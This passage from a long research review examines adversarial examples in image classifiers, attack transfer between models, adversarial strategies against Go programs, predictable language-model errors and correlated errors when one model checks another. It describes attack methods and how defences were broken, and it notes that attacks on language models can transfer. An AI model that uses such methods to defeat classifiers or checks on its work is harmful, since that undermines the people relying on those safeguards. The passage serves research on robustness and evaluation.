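Several of these explanations could be true of the same network. In the animal example, a learner could combine robust features, such as resemblance to a cat, into a non-robust one, the total resemblance to 50 animals. Li and colleagues suggest that deep networks do something similar in a more complex form.

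The averaging explanation could also account for the result of the relabelled-dataset experiment. Under this explanation, an attacked picture of a cat contains faint traces of all 50 vehicles. A new network trained on many such pictures, all labelled "vehicle", could learn from the traces to recognise real vehicles. Gorton and Lewis make a similar argument for superposition, in which attacks activate combinations of features that are useful on ordinary pictures. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that adversarial changes contain real information about the classes, but it does not show that every learner would use this information in a fragile way.

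### Does a different bias remove the problem?

If the learner is largely responsible for adversarial examples, a network with a more suitable bias should be robust without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to build one by imitating human vision. They gave a network several versions of each picture at once, with resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, and added noise and small shifts in position, contrast and colour. This imitates the constant small movements of people's eyes and the blurrier vision away from the centre of gaze.

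They also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the network's middle layers often still indicate a dog. They trained a classifier on each of several layers and combined the answers with CrossMax, a method that limits the influence of any single layer. They tested the resulting network with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, allowing each value in a picture to change by at most 8 out of 255. They reported that it classified about 72% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and about 48% on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. These results were close to or better than those of the best networks with adversarial training. Stronger attacks on the network produced changes that people could recognise as features of the new class.

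Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the attacks had been too weak. Such attacks calculate which small change to the picture increases the error most. The network's random noise and the CrossMax step made these calculations unreliable, so an attack could fail even when an adversarial example existed. To check this, they modified the network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found only 60% of these examples.

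They then trained the defence with its released code, which gave a somewhat lower starting accuracy than the original paper had reported, and improved the attack in stages:

| Attack | Correct on CIFAR-10 | Correct on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer standard attack | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack designed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
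| Also averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps and a different measure of error | 11.3% | 13.8% |

An earlier version of their evaluation had a bug that let the attack make much larger changes than the rules allowed. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, documented the bug and argued that the defence keeps non-trivial robustness under correctly limited attacks. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, so the bug does not explain the drop. The 100 test pictures used are enough to show that the original estimate was far too high, but too few to measure the remaining robustness precisely.

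The defence is therefore weak evidence that a bias closer to human vision gives robustness. It also changed only part of the learner, a standard ResNet that had already been trained in the usual way on ImageNet and may have kept most of the fragile features it learned there. The failure does not rule out that a more thorough change could work, such as the activation function that worked in two-layer networks.

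Adversarial training has been more successful. Ilyas and colleagues describe it as imposing a preference for certain features, so it too changes the learner's bias, though it does so by training the network on altered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of test pictures correctly without an attack and 75.28% under attack, with the same limit of 8 out of 255. Attacks therefore still caused errors on about a fifth of the pictures that the model normally classified correctly.

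The best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered pictures, 5.9 percentage points more than the robust one. Part of this gap may come from differences in design, but when Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate. We would expect lower accuracy whether robust networks have to give up features that help on ordinary pictures or have to store fewer features to avoid interference, so the gap does not show which explanation is right.

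## Why does an adversarial example made for one model fool another?

An adversarial example transfers when an input altered to fool one model also fools another. The search for the alteration usually uses a single model's weights, so it could easily exploit quirks of that model alone. If the altered input also fools a separately trained model, the two models share an error on that particular input, and not just a general weakness to attack.

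### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three small networks. Two had the same layout but learned from different halves. The third had a different layout and learned from the first half. The researchers altered test digits just enough to fool one network every time, then tested the other networks on them. These minimal changes transferred poorly. Between the two networks with the same layout, they produced error rates of 5.9% in one direction and 8.2% in the other, compared with about 2% for random noise of similar size.

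A minimal change stops just past the point where the first network's answer flips, so a second network that differs only slightly may still get the digit right. Transfer rose sharply when the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 on the 0-to-1 brightness scale:

| What the two networks had in common | Errors on the altered digits, in each direction |
|---|---|
| Training half only | 98% and 96% |
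| Layout only | 43% and 27% |
| Neither | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | Under 3% |

Sharing training data mattered much more than sharing a layout, although the layouts differed only in their number of units. The attacks transferred between models trained on different halves of the data, so they did not depend on particular training digits. But both halves came from the same collection and would contain many of the same patterns.

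### Transfer between kinds of learner

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared five kinds of learner on the same digits:

- neural networks
- logistic regression, which is a linear classifier
- support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes
- decision trees, which ask a series of questions about the input
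- nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training digits

They first trained five versions of each learner on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between versions of logistic regression, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. The other three kinds of learner were more resistant. Transfer is high for logistic regression because two such models learn similar weights from different samples, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows with 3s and 7s, so the same changes to the pixels mislead both.

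Adversarial examples transferred unevenly between different kinds of learner. A support vector machine misclassified 91% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.8% and 38%, depending on which model the attack was made for. A majority vote among all five learners still misclassified 44% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression.

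These attacks changed pixels by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. A decision tree can change its answer when a single pixel crosses a threshold, so some of its errors may come from the size of the changes rather than from a weakness it shares with the other model.

### The same picture, but rarely the chosen answer

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested larger networks on 100 ImageNet pictures that all five of their networks classified correctly. When they altered the pictures to fool one network, changing them by an average of about 23 of the 255 brightness levels, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of them correctly. Changes of less than 2 levels fooled the original network but did not transfer well. Three of the networks were ResNets, and attacks made for one ResNet did not consistently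 transfer better to the other ResNets than attacks made for networks of other designs.

An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer. When Liu and colleagues did this, the network they attacked always gave the chosen label, but the other networks gave it for at most 4% of the pictures. Networks that fail together can still make the same mistake. The researchers gradually altered a photograph of an anemone fish in the direction that most increased another network's error, and the first wrong answer from all three ResNets was "orange".

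Attacks designed to fool four networks at once transferred much better. A fifth network, which wasn't used to design them, gave the chosen wrong label for 11% to 46% of the pictures. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the fifth network was right on at most 6% of the pictures, even though the changes were smaller than before. So some changes do fool many networks, but a search that uses only one network tends to find changes that depend partly on that network.

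### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates how many independent ways there are to fool two networks at once. It treats each change to a picture as a direction in the space of possible pictures and looks for directions at right angles to each other. Suppose a change in the most damaging direction increases the error five times as much as needed to fool a network. Changes that point partly away from that direction can still succeed, and there is room for 5², or 25, changes at right angles to each other that each increase the error just enough.

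"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports tests on pairs of MNIST networks. For two fully connected networks, an average of about 44 perpendicular directions fooled the network under attack, and about 25 of these also fooled the other network. Random combinations of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the first, and only about 2 of them transferred. All these counts depend on how large a change the attacker may make.

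Transfer also requires the two networks to change their answers at nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far they had to alter an image of a digit to reach a model's decision boundary, where its answer changes. In the adversarial direction, the average distance was 1.64, and the two networks' boundaries were only about 0.32 apart. Their attacks used changes of length 5, which was usually enough to cross both.

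For most pairs of models, including a neural network and a linear model, the boundaries were also close together in other directions, such as towards an ordinary digit of another class. The models therefore seem to have learned similar rules overall, not just the same isolated weak points. Liu and colleagues found that the boundaries of the ImageNet networks also lined up, even though the networks' most damaging directions were nearly perpendicular to each other.

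### A task without transfer

Tramèr and colleagues fooled several models without using a model to design the attack. They calculated the average image of a 3 and of a 7, then shifted each digit's image away from its own average and towards the other. The digits were still easy to read, although some contained a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
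|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The weakness comes from a pattern in the data that all four models use, but the convolutional network depends on it much less.

They then built a task in which attacks do not transfer. They set two pixels at the centre of each picture to have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. Neither pixel is informative by itself, so a linear model cannot use this cue. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product gives the right answer every time.

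On the original digits, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the linear and quadratic models. With the added cue, both models were still easy to fool, but by different changes. Changes to the centre pixels fooled only the quadratic model, and the usual faint changes fooled only the linear one. An attacker had to combine the two to fool both models. Two accurate models trained on the same data can therefore both be fragile without sharing adversarial examples, if their biases lead them to use different patterns.

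### Shared patterns or shared storage?

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by non-robust features. If two networks rely on the same useful but fragile pattern, a change that reverses it will fool both. To test this, they trained five network designs on their relabelled dataset, in which only the tiny alterations made with a ResNet-50 were useful for predicting the real classes. The better a design did on ordinary pictures after this training, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of that design. This also held for attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class.

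Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples not to transfer, and a new network could learn nothing useful from them. This result also fits the explanation. However, five network designs are a small sample. The networks also learned from pictures in the same collection, so the test does not show whether they would find the same fragile patterns in different data.

Stevinson and colleagues attribute transfer to superposition. If two networks arrange their features in the same way, the same change to the input causes the same interference between features in both. They tested this on a seven-class version of their artificial task, using networks of the same design, each with a two-dimensional layer, trained from different random starting weights.

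When evidence for each class appeared independently, the networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in linked pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When the classes formed a cycle and evidence for neighbouring classes tended to appear together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. As in Shah's experiments with ensembles, networks of one design shared their errors only when the data favoured one solution over the others.

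The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns what networks learn and the other how they store it. But learned patterns alone don't easily explain the 5% result, because the networks had all learned to use the same evidence and differed mainly in how they stored it. The evidence from real pictures is less direct. Vision transformers trained from different starting weights had similar patterns of overlap between classes, with cats stored closer to dogs, for example, but the transfer rates above were measured only on the artificial task.

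Training itself may also make networks vulnerable to similar perturbations. BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, trained two networks to tell cats from dogs, starting from different random weights and using different batches of pictures. At first, the directions of the most damaging perturbations for the two networks were about 90° apart, as random directions would be. After one training step the angle was below 40°, although both networks' accuracy was still at chance. BenShmuel found that the first updates change the weights of both networks in similar ways, even when the batches have no pictures in common.

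This could give networks a shared weakness before they have learned anything about cats or dogs. But BenShmuel counted exactly opposite directions as aligned, so a change that harms one network could help the other. The nearly perpendicular directions in Liu's fully trained networks also suggest that early alignment does not always last.

### When transfer fails

The largest recent comparison covers deepfake detectors, which classify pictures of faces as real or fake. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on faces) and five sets of training fakes. They then used two attacks to alter fake pictures so that a detector would classify them as real. One was a version of AutoAttack, and the other searched for changes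 that still work after slight rotation, shifting, resizing and noise.

Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they were made for. On other detectors, they succeeded an average of only 7% and 20% of the time. Mamede and colleagues estimated how much each shared factor raised the success rate when the other factors stayed the same:

| Shared factor | AutoAttack (percentage points) | Other attack (percentage points) |
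|---|---|---|
| Exact design | 22 | 13 |
| Pretraining | 9 | 21 |
| Training fakes | 3 | 19 |
| Broad type of design (convolutional or transformer) | 4 | 7 |

Mamede and colleagues found that shared design and shared data both increase transfer, and that which matters more depends on the attack. They trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

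Detectors also share more weaknesses than the low averages suggest. For each picture and target, the researchers checked whether any available attack worked, excluding attacks made on detectors that had the target's exact design or were trained on its complete set of fakes. On average, at least one attack succeeded for 64% of the pictures. This is an upper limit, because a real attacker would not know in advance which attack to use. But it shows that a detector can resist adversarial examples made on most other detectors and still share errors with a few of those detectors.

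Transfer also depends on what the attacker changes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks on the input could transfer, while equally successful attacks on a model's internal representation failed to transfer unless the two models' representations were closely aligned. Stevinson and colleagues' theory suggests why. If one network's internal representation is a rotated copy of another's, the best change to the input is the same for both, but the matching internal change points in a different direction in each. An internal attack's failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence that two models have different weaknesses. Some attacks on language models also transfer.

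Some training methods reduce transfer. Wiedeman and Wang did so by making networks' features less correlated, according to Stevinson and colleagues. Adversarial training helped only slightly in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment. It increased the average distance between the two networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63, so a change of about 2.3 (1.64 + 0.63) was typically enough to fool both, well below the 5 that the attack allowed.

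Adversarial training can also help an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 models and found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transferred better than those made on ordinary models. This is probably because robust models change their answers only when the attack adds recognisable features of another class, which other models also detect. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), pictures altered using public models misled commercial ones, and one picture contained a visible figure and legible fragments of words. Such transfer is weaker evidence of a shared quirk, because the models are partly responding to something that is really in the picture.

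### A blind spot in Go

Attacks can also transfer between programs that play the board game Go, where the attack is a way of playing rather than a small change to an input. Players capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that beats KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by getting it to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although it otherwise plays poorly. One of the paper's authors learned the strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several other programs that normally play far better than any human.

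KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small patches and combines the results, which could make it hard to detect that a long chain of stones closes into a ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a professional-level program that used a vision transformer instead, and found that ring attacks beat it too.

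Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, the program rarely loses games by misjudging one. The programs would then share the weakness because each generates similar training data for itself. The evidence is indirect, however, because the experiment rules out only biases specific to convolutional networks, and the two designs could still share others.

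Missing examples do not seem to be the whole explanation either. KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and later versions defended well against the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched extensively before each move. They also alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, a new attacker still won 81% of games against the final version at a moderate level of search, again using a ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, and even a novice can learn how from a short explanation. The networks seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

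## Which errors of language models does their training predict?

Researchers noticed most of the errors described so far before they had an explanation for them. Predicting a system's failures from its training, and then checking for them, is a stronger test of a theory. Large language models suit this test because their initial training has a clearly stated objective, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text taken mostly from the internet.

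### Probable and improbable answers

In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued that a model trained to predict the next word should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of their tasks was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, however improbable the decoded sentence is.

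Their argument uses Bayes' rule. A model's answer is the output it rates most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. For a cipher, it should be zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second factor, how probable the answer is as ordinary text, should make no difference. But a network's estimates are rarely exact. Some wrong answers get a first factor slightly above zero, and the network can then produce one of them because it is more probable as ordinary text than the correct answer.

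In one test, the message read that some people's names were "chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 gave "changed" instead. Suppose the model rates the fit to the letters at 0.95 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", and the sentence with "changed" is 100 times as probable in ordinary text. Multiplying fit by relative probability gives 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "chanted" and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "changed", so the wrong sentence gets about 84% of the probability. If the message had contained "changed", the same uncertainty about the letters would have left less than a 0.1% chance of error.

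GPT-4's accuracy followed the predicted pattern. The figures for the cipher and for counting come from Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*:

| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a sequence of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
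| Count the letters in a list | 97% (30 letters) | 17% (29 letters) |

The last row fits because the number 30 is more common in text than 29.

A model's estimate of how well an answer fits the input should be less exact for tasks that rarely appear in the training text. Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, is as complex as rot-12 but more than 100 times as common online, partly because forum users hide spoilers with it. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, but under 3% with any other shift. Its wrong answers were often well-known sayings or quotations, including Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule implies this too, because a model with almost no information about fit can rely only on the probability of the text.

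McCoy and colleagues also predicted that the probability of the input would matter less, because networks can usually handle new inputs of a familiar kind. Input probability made little difference on most tasks, but it made a large difference when models had to recall a public figure's birthday, the kind of rare fact that models also hallucinate.

These tests used simple prompts and deliberately difficult tasks, so they show which cases are harder rather than the best a model can do. They also don't show that next-word prediction in particular causes the errors, since McCoy and colleagues expect the same sensitivity in any system that models the probability of text. If McCoy and colleagues are right, the errors depend on the training text as well as the training method, and models trained on similar text should tend to give the same wrong but probable answers.

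### Does the effect remain?

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1. It was often much more accurate than earlier models, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On all four tasks in this comparison, it also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

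The disadvantage on rare tasks had almost disappeared in o1. But its scores on some tests were close to perfect, which could hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tests harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the encoded sentences were less probable, it decoded rot-13 better than rot-12. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word about as accurately as from the first, but used far more reasoning tokens.

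In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked GPT-4o to decode Caesar ciphers of English texts and of nonsense words. With shifts of 3, 6 and 9, it decoded 100%, 80% and 68% of the English texts, but only 28%, 40% and 32% of the nonsense. Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised what common words look like in code. This is plausible for a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used and many websites copy, but less plausible for 6 and 9, where the gap was still 40 and 36 percentage points. Each percentage comes from only 25 texts, however.

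The evidence from later models comes from different tasks, so it is less direct. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, each with a different right answer from the original. More often than not, the models still used the original puzzle's reasoning. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar error on the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant should switch doors after the host opens one with no prize behind it. In an altered version the contestant should stay, but several models still answered "switch". When the researchers disguised well-known probability puzzles without changing their structure, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. A familiar answer is usually a probable one, so these errors fit the prediction, but a model could also make them by misreading the question.

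Models also still struggle with rare tasks. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, at a very high reasoning setting, on programming languages that few people use. When GPT-5.4 failed in the less obscure ones, such as Brainfuck, which has about 2,000 projects on GitHub, it mostly wrote valid code with faulty logic. In the rarest languages, it often could not write valid code. The languages also differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rarity.

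*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes a better-controlled experiment, in which researchers inserted examples of particular tasks into the training text at chosen rates. The larger models, with up to 4 billion weights, learned rare tasks that the smaller ones did not. The effect of task frequency should therefore shrink as models grow, though any given model may still fail on tasks that are rare enough.

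### Facts learned in one direction

Next-word prediction also leads to errors when a model has to recall a fact in the reverse of the order it appeared in training. A model that trains on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" learns to predict the title from the name, but the sentence doesn't train it to predict the name from the title.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts that each linked a name to a description. When the training sentences gave the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they gave the name first, it never could, and it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. A model can reverse a fact that appears in its prompt, so the failure is not one of logic.

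They found a similar gap with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it could name the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because outsiders do not know how often each order of the names appeared in GPT-4's training text.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that the reversal curse occurs in a simplified model. The model needs one block of a weight matrix for forward facts and another for reversed ones. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than a wrong one.

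Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) say in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because so many facts are rare. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that presenting facts in both orders largely removes it.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested which part of training affects whether models can answer reversed questions. Models trained only on next-word prediction scored near 0%. Models that also had to predict hidden words did better. On questions about invented celebrities, BERT scored 86% and a version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 45%. But accuracy fell back to 0% if training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. This is good evidence that the objective causes the failure, because changing what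 the model had to predict was enough to reduce the error or bring it back.

Even in the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the models had learned two separate facts. The extra training seems to teach the models the reverse of each fact without changing their tendency to learn facts in only one direction.

### Functions that depend on every symbol

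The transformer architecture makes some functions hard to learn, whatever the training text. One measure of this difficulty is a function's sensitivity, which is the number of input symbols that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. Parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s, has the highest possible sensitivity, n for a string of n digits, because flipping any digit changes the answer. A function that checks whether most of the digits are 1s has a sensitivity that grows only as √n, and one that returns the first digit has a sensitivity of 1.

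Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function of long inputs, tiny random changes to its weights will change its answers substantially. Weights that compute parity exist, but they are isolated, which makes them hard for gradient descent to find. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 digits, solutions for parity became more fragile as the strings grew longer, while the fragility of solutions for three less sensitive functions hardly changed.

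The researchers also trained transformers on some of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs to a random function. On the remaining inputs, the networks' answers followed a less sensitive function than the true one. This is a form of simplicity bias, and it predicts that when a transformer errs, it will tend to underestimate how much each symbol matters.

Recurrent networks, which keep a running state as they read, learn parity easily. A transformer can keep a similar running state by writing out intermediate steps. Each step combines the parity so far with one new digit, so it depends on only two symbols however long the string is. With such steps, the solutions Hahn and Rofin found were robust even for strings of about 300 digits.

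Later work supports this account. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper limit on the error of an idealised learner. For parity, the limit grows linearly with length if the learner writes out its steps and exponentially if it does not. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained to write steps had perfect accuracy on strings of 8 to 256 digits, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps. Other transformers learned parity without writing steps in 15 of 18 runs when training also gave them the running parity as a target at each digit. The architecture can therefore compute parity in one pass, but transformers trained on the final answer alone did not learn to do so.

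*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 got the parity of 11000 wrong. Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies to very long inputs, so it does not predict an error on five digits. The tokenization of the digits may matter more.

### Letters inside tokens

A language model receives each token as a code number, without the letters or digits inside it. A string such as 11000 may arrive as one or two tokens instead of five digits, and "strawberry" as two or three tokens. To count the r's in "strawberry", a model must have learned how each token is spelled and then add up the r's across tokens. *PHANTOM RECALL* mentions the "strawberry problem", a widely shared example of models miscounting letters.

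Encoding is an incomplete explanation, because all five models that McCoy and colleagues tested could reliably spell their tokens. It also does not explain why GPT-4 was so much better at counting 30 letters than 29. Encoding seems to add a step at which errors can occur, while the probability of the answer affects which errors do occur. Reasoning can largely overcome the difficulty, since o1 formed acronyms from second letters with 99.9% accuracy.

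*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that encoding also makes long numbers harder to copy, because it can split them into many tokens. If each token has an independent chance ε of being wrong, the chance of a perfect copy of T tokens is

(1 − ε)^T

If a model makes errors independently on 0.1% of tokens, it will copy 1,000 tokens perfectly about 37% of the time and 3,000 tokens about 5% of the time. Real errors may not be independent, so these figures illustrate why length matters but are not a reliable forecast.

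A lack of training examples can also cause failures that look like encoding problems. *EsoLang-Bench* reports 0% accuracy on Whitespace, a programming language written entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks. An analysis ruled out the splitting of text into tokens as the reason and attributed the failure to a lack of training examples.

### Which predictions came before the data?

The predictions about probable text have the strongest record. The first version of *Embers of Autoregression* (September 2023) published them alongside the first test results, so readers cannot tell whether the predictions or the results came first. But Claude 3, Llama 3 and o1 came out in 2024, so the tests on them came after the predictions. Claude 3 and Llama 3 were significantly more accurate on probable answers in all five tasks that tested this, except for Claude 3 on acronyms. The theory predicted the direction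 of these effects but not their size.

The reversal failure surprised researchers. Berglund and colleagues left its cause open. Two months later, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) partly attributed it to the training objective. That explanation implied that models trained to fill in hidden words should do better, and later experiments confirmed this. Researchers had documented the difficulty with parity by 2020, four years before Hahn and Rofin explained it.

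Several of these failures have shrunk or disappeared. Writing out steps solves parity, training in both directions largely fixes reversal, and reasoning greatly reduced o1's errors on rare tasks. Scale also helps, and *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* reports that accuracy at multiplying numbers up to 99 rose from 55.0% in the smallest of seven Qwen2.5 models to 98.6% in the largest, though even the largest was error-free only for numbers up to 42. The small models' accuracy was also closely related to how often the relevant text appeared online. McCoy and colleagues suggest letting models run code, which would decode an improbable sentence as reliably as a probable one.

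A prediction about systems trained in a particular way can be correct even if later training removes the error, so it does not establish a permanent limit. In 2020, Hahn proved that transformers of two simplified kinds cannot compute parity for strings of every length. Two years later, Chiang and Cholak showed that adding layer normalisation, a standard component, makes this computation possible in principle, although they could not get gradient descent to find the solution.

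## How often do different models make the same mistake?

If models trained on similar text tend to give the same probable but wrong answers, one model may miss many errors when checking another's answers. How many it misses depends on how often each model errs and how much their errors overlap.

To measure how much two models' errors overlap, researchers record a 1 for each question a model gets wrong and a 0 for each one it gets right. The error correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two models' lists. It is zero if the models' errors are independent, and positive if they miss the same questions more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance.

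### From error rates to joint errors

If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the share of questions that both get wrong is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁ × p₂ is the overlap we would expect if the models' errors were independent. The two square roots are the standard deviations of the models' lists. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to study how well one model can check another.

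Suppose one model is wrong on 10% of questions and the other on 5%. The standard deviations are 0.3 and about 0.218, which gives:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Share of the better model's errors that the other gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

Both models can be wrong on the same case at most 5% of the time, because the better model makes no more errors than that. The correlation between their errors cannot reach 1, because the worse model makes some errors that the better one does not. The number of joint errors can therefore vary tenfold even when the two error rates stay the same.

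The formula counts every question that both models get wrong, even when their wrong answers differ. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, but for other questions, researchers have to count identical wrong answers separately.

### Independently written programs

Correlated failure can also occur without machine learning. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The case for this method assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

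Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs and checked their outputs against a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and in two of those cases eight programs failed.

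The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities. The task included deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer overlooked one of these cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch individual slips but miss shared misunderstandings.

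*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and 121 of the 210 possible pairs among them failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

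The excess looks misleadingly small compared with 1986 because one very unreliable program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, accounts for much of the expected overlap. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, the expected number of joint failures was under 3 and the actual number was 419.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and the majority was wrong on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. The worst group failed on 419. Voting removed only the faults peculiar to one program, so any fault that two of the three shared remained.

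### The same wrong option

The largest study of language models is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They collected answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They then counted how often the two models had chosen the same wrong option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models chose wrong options at random |
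|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

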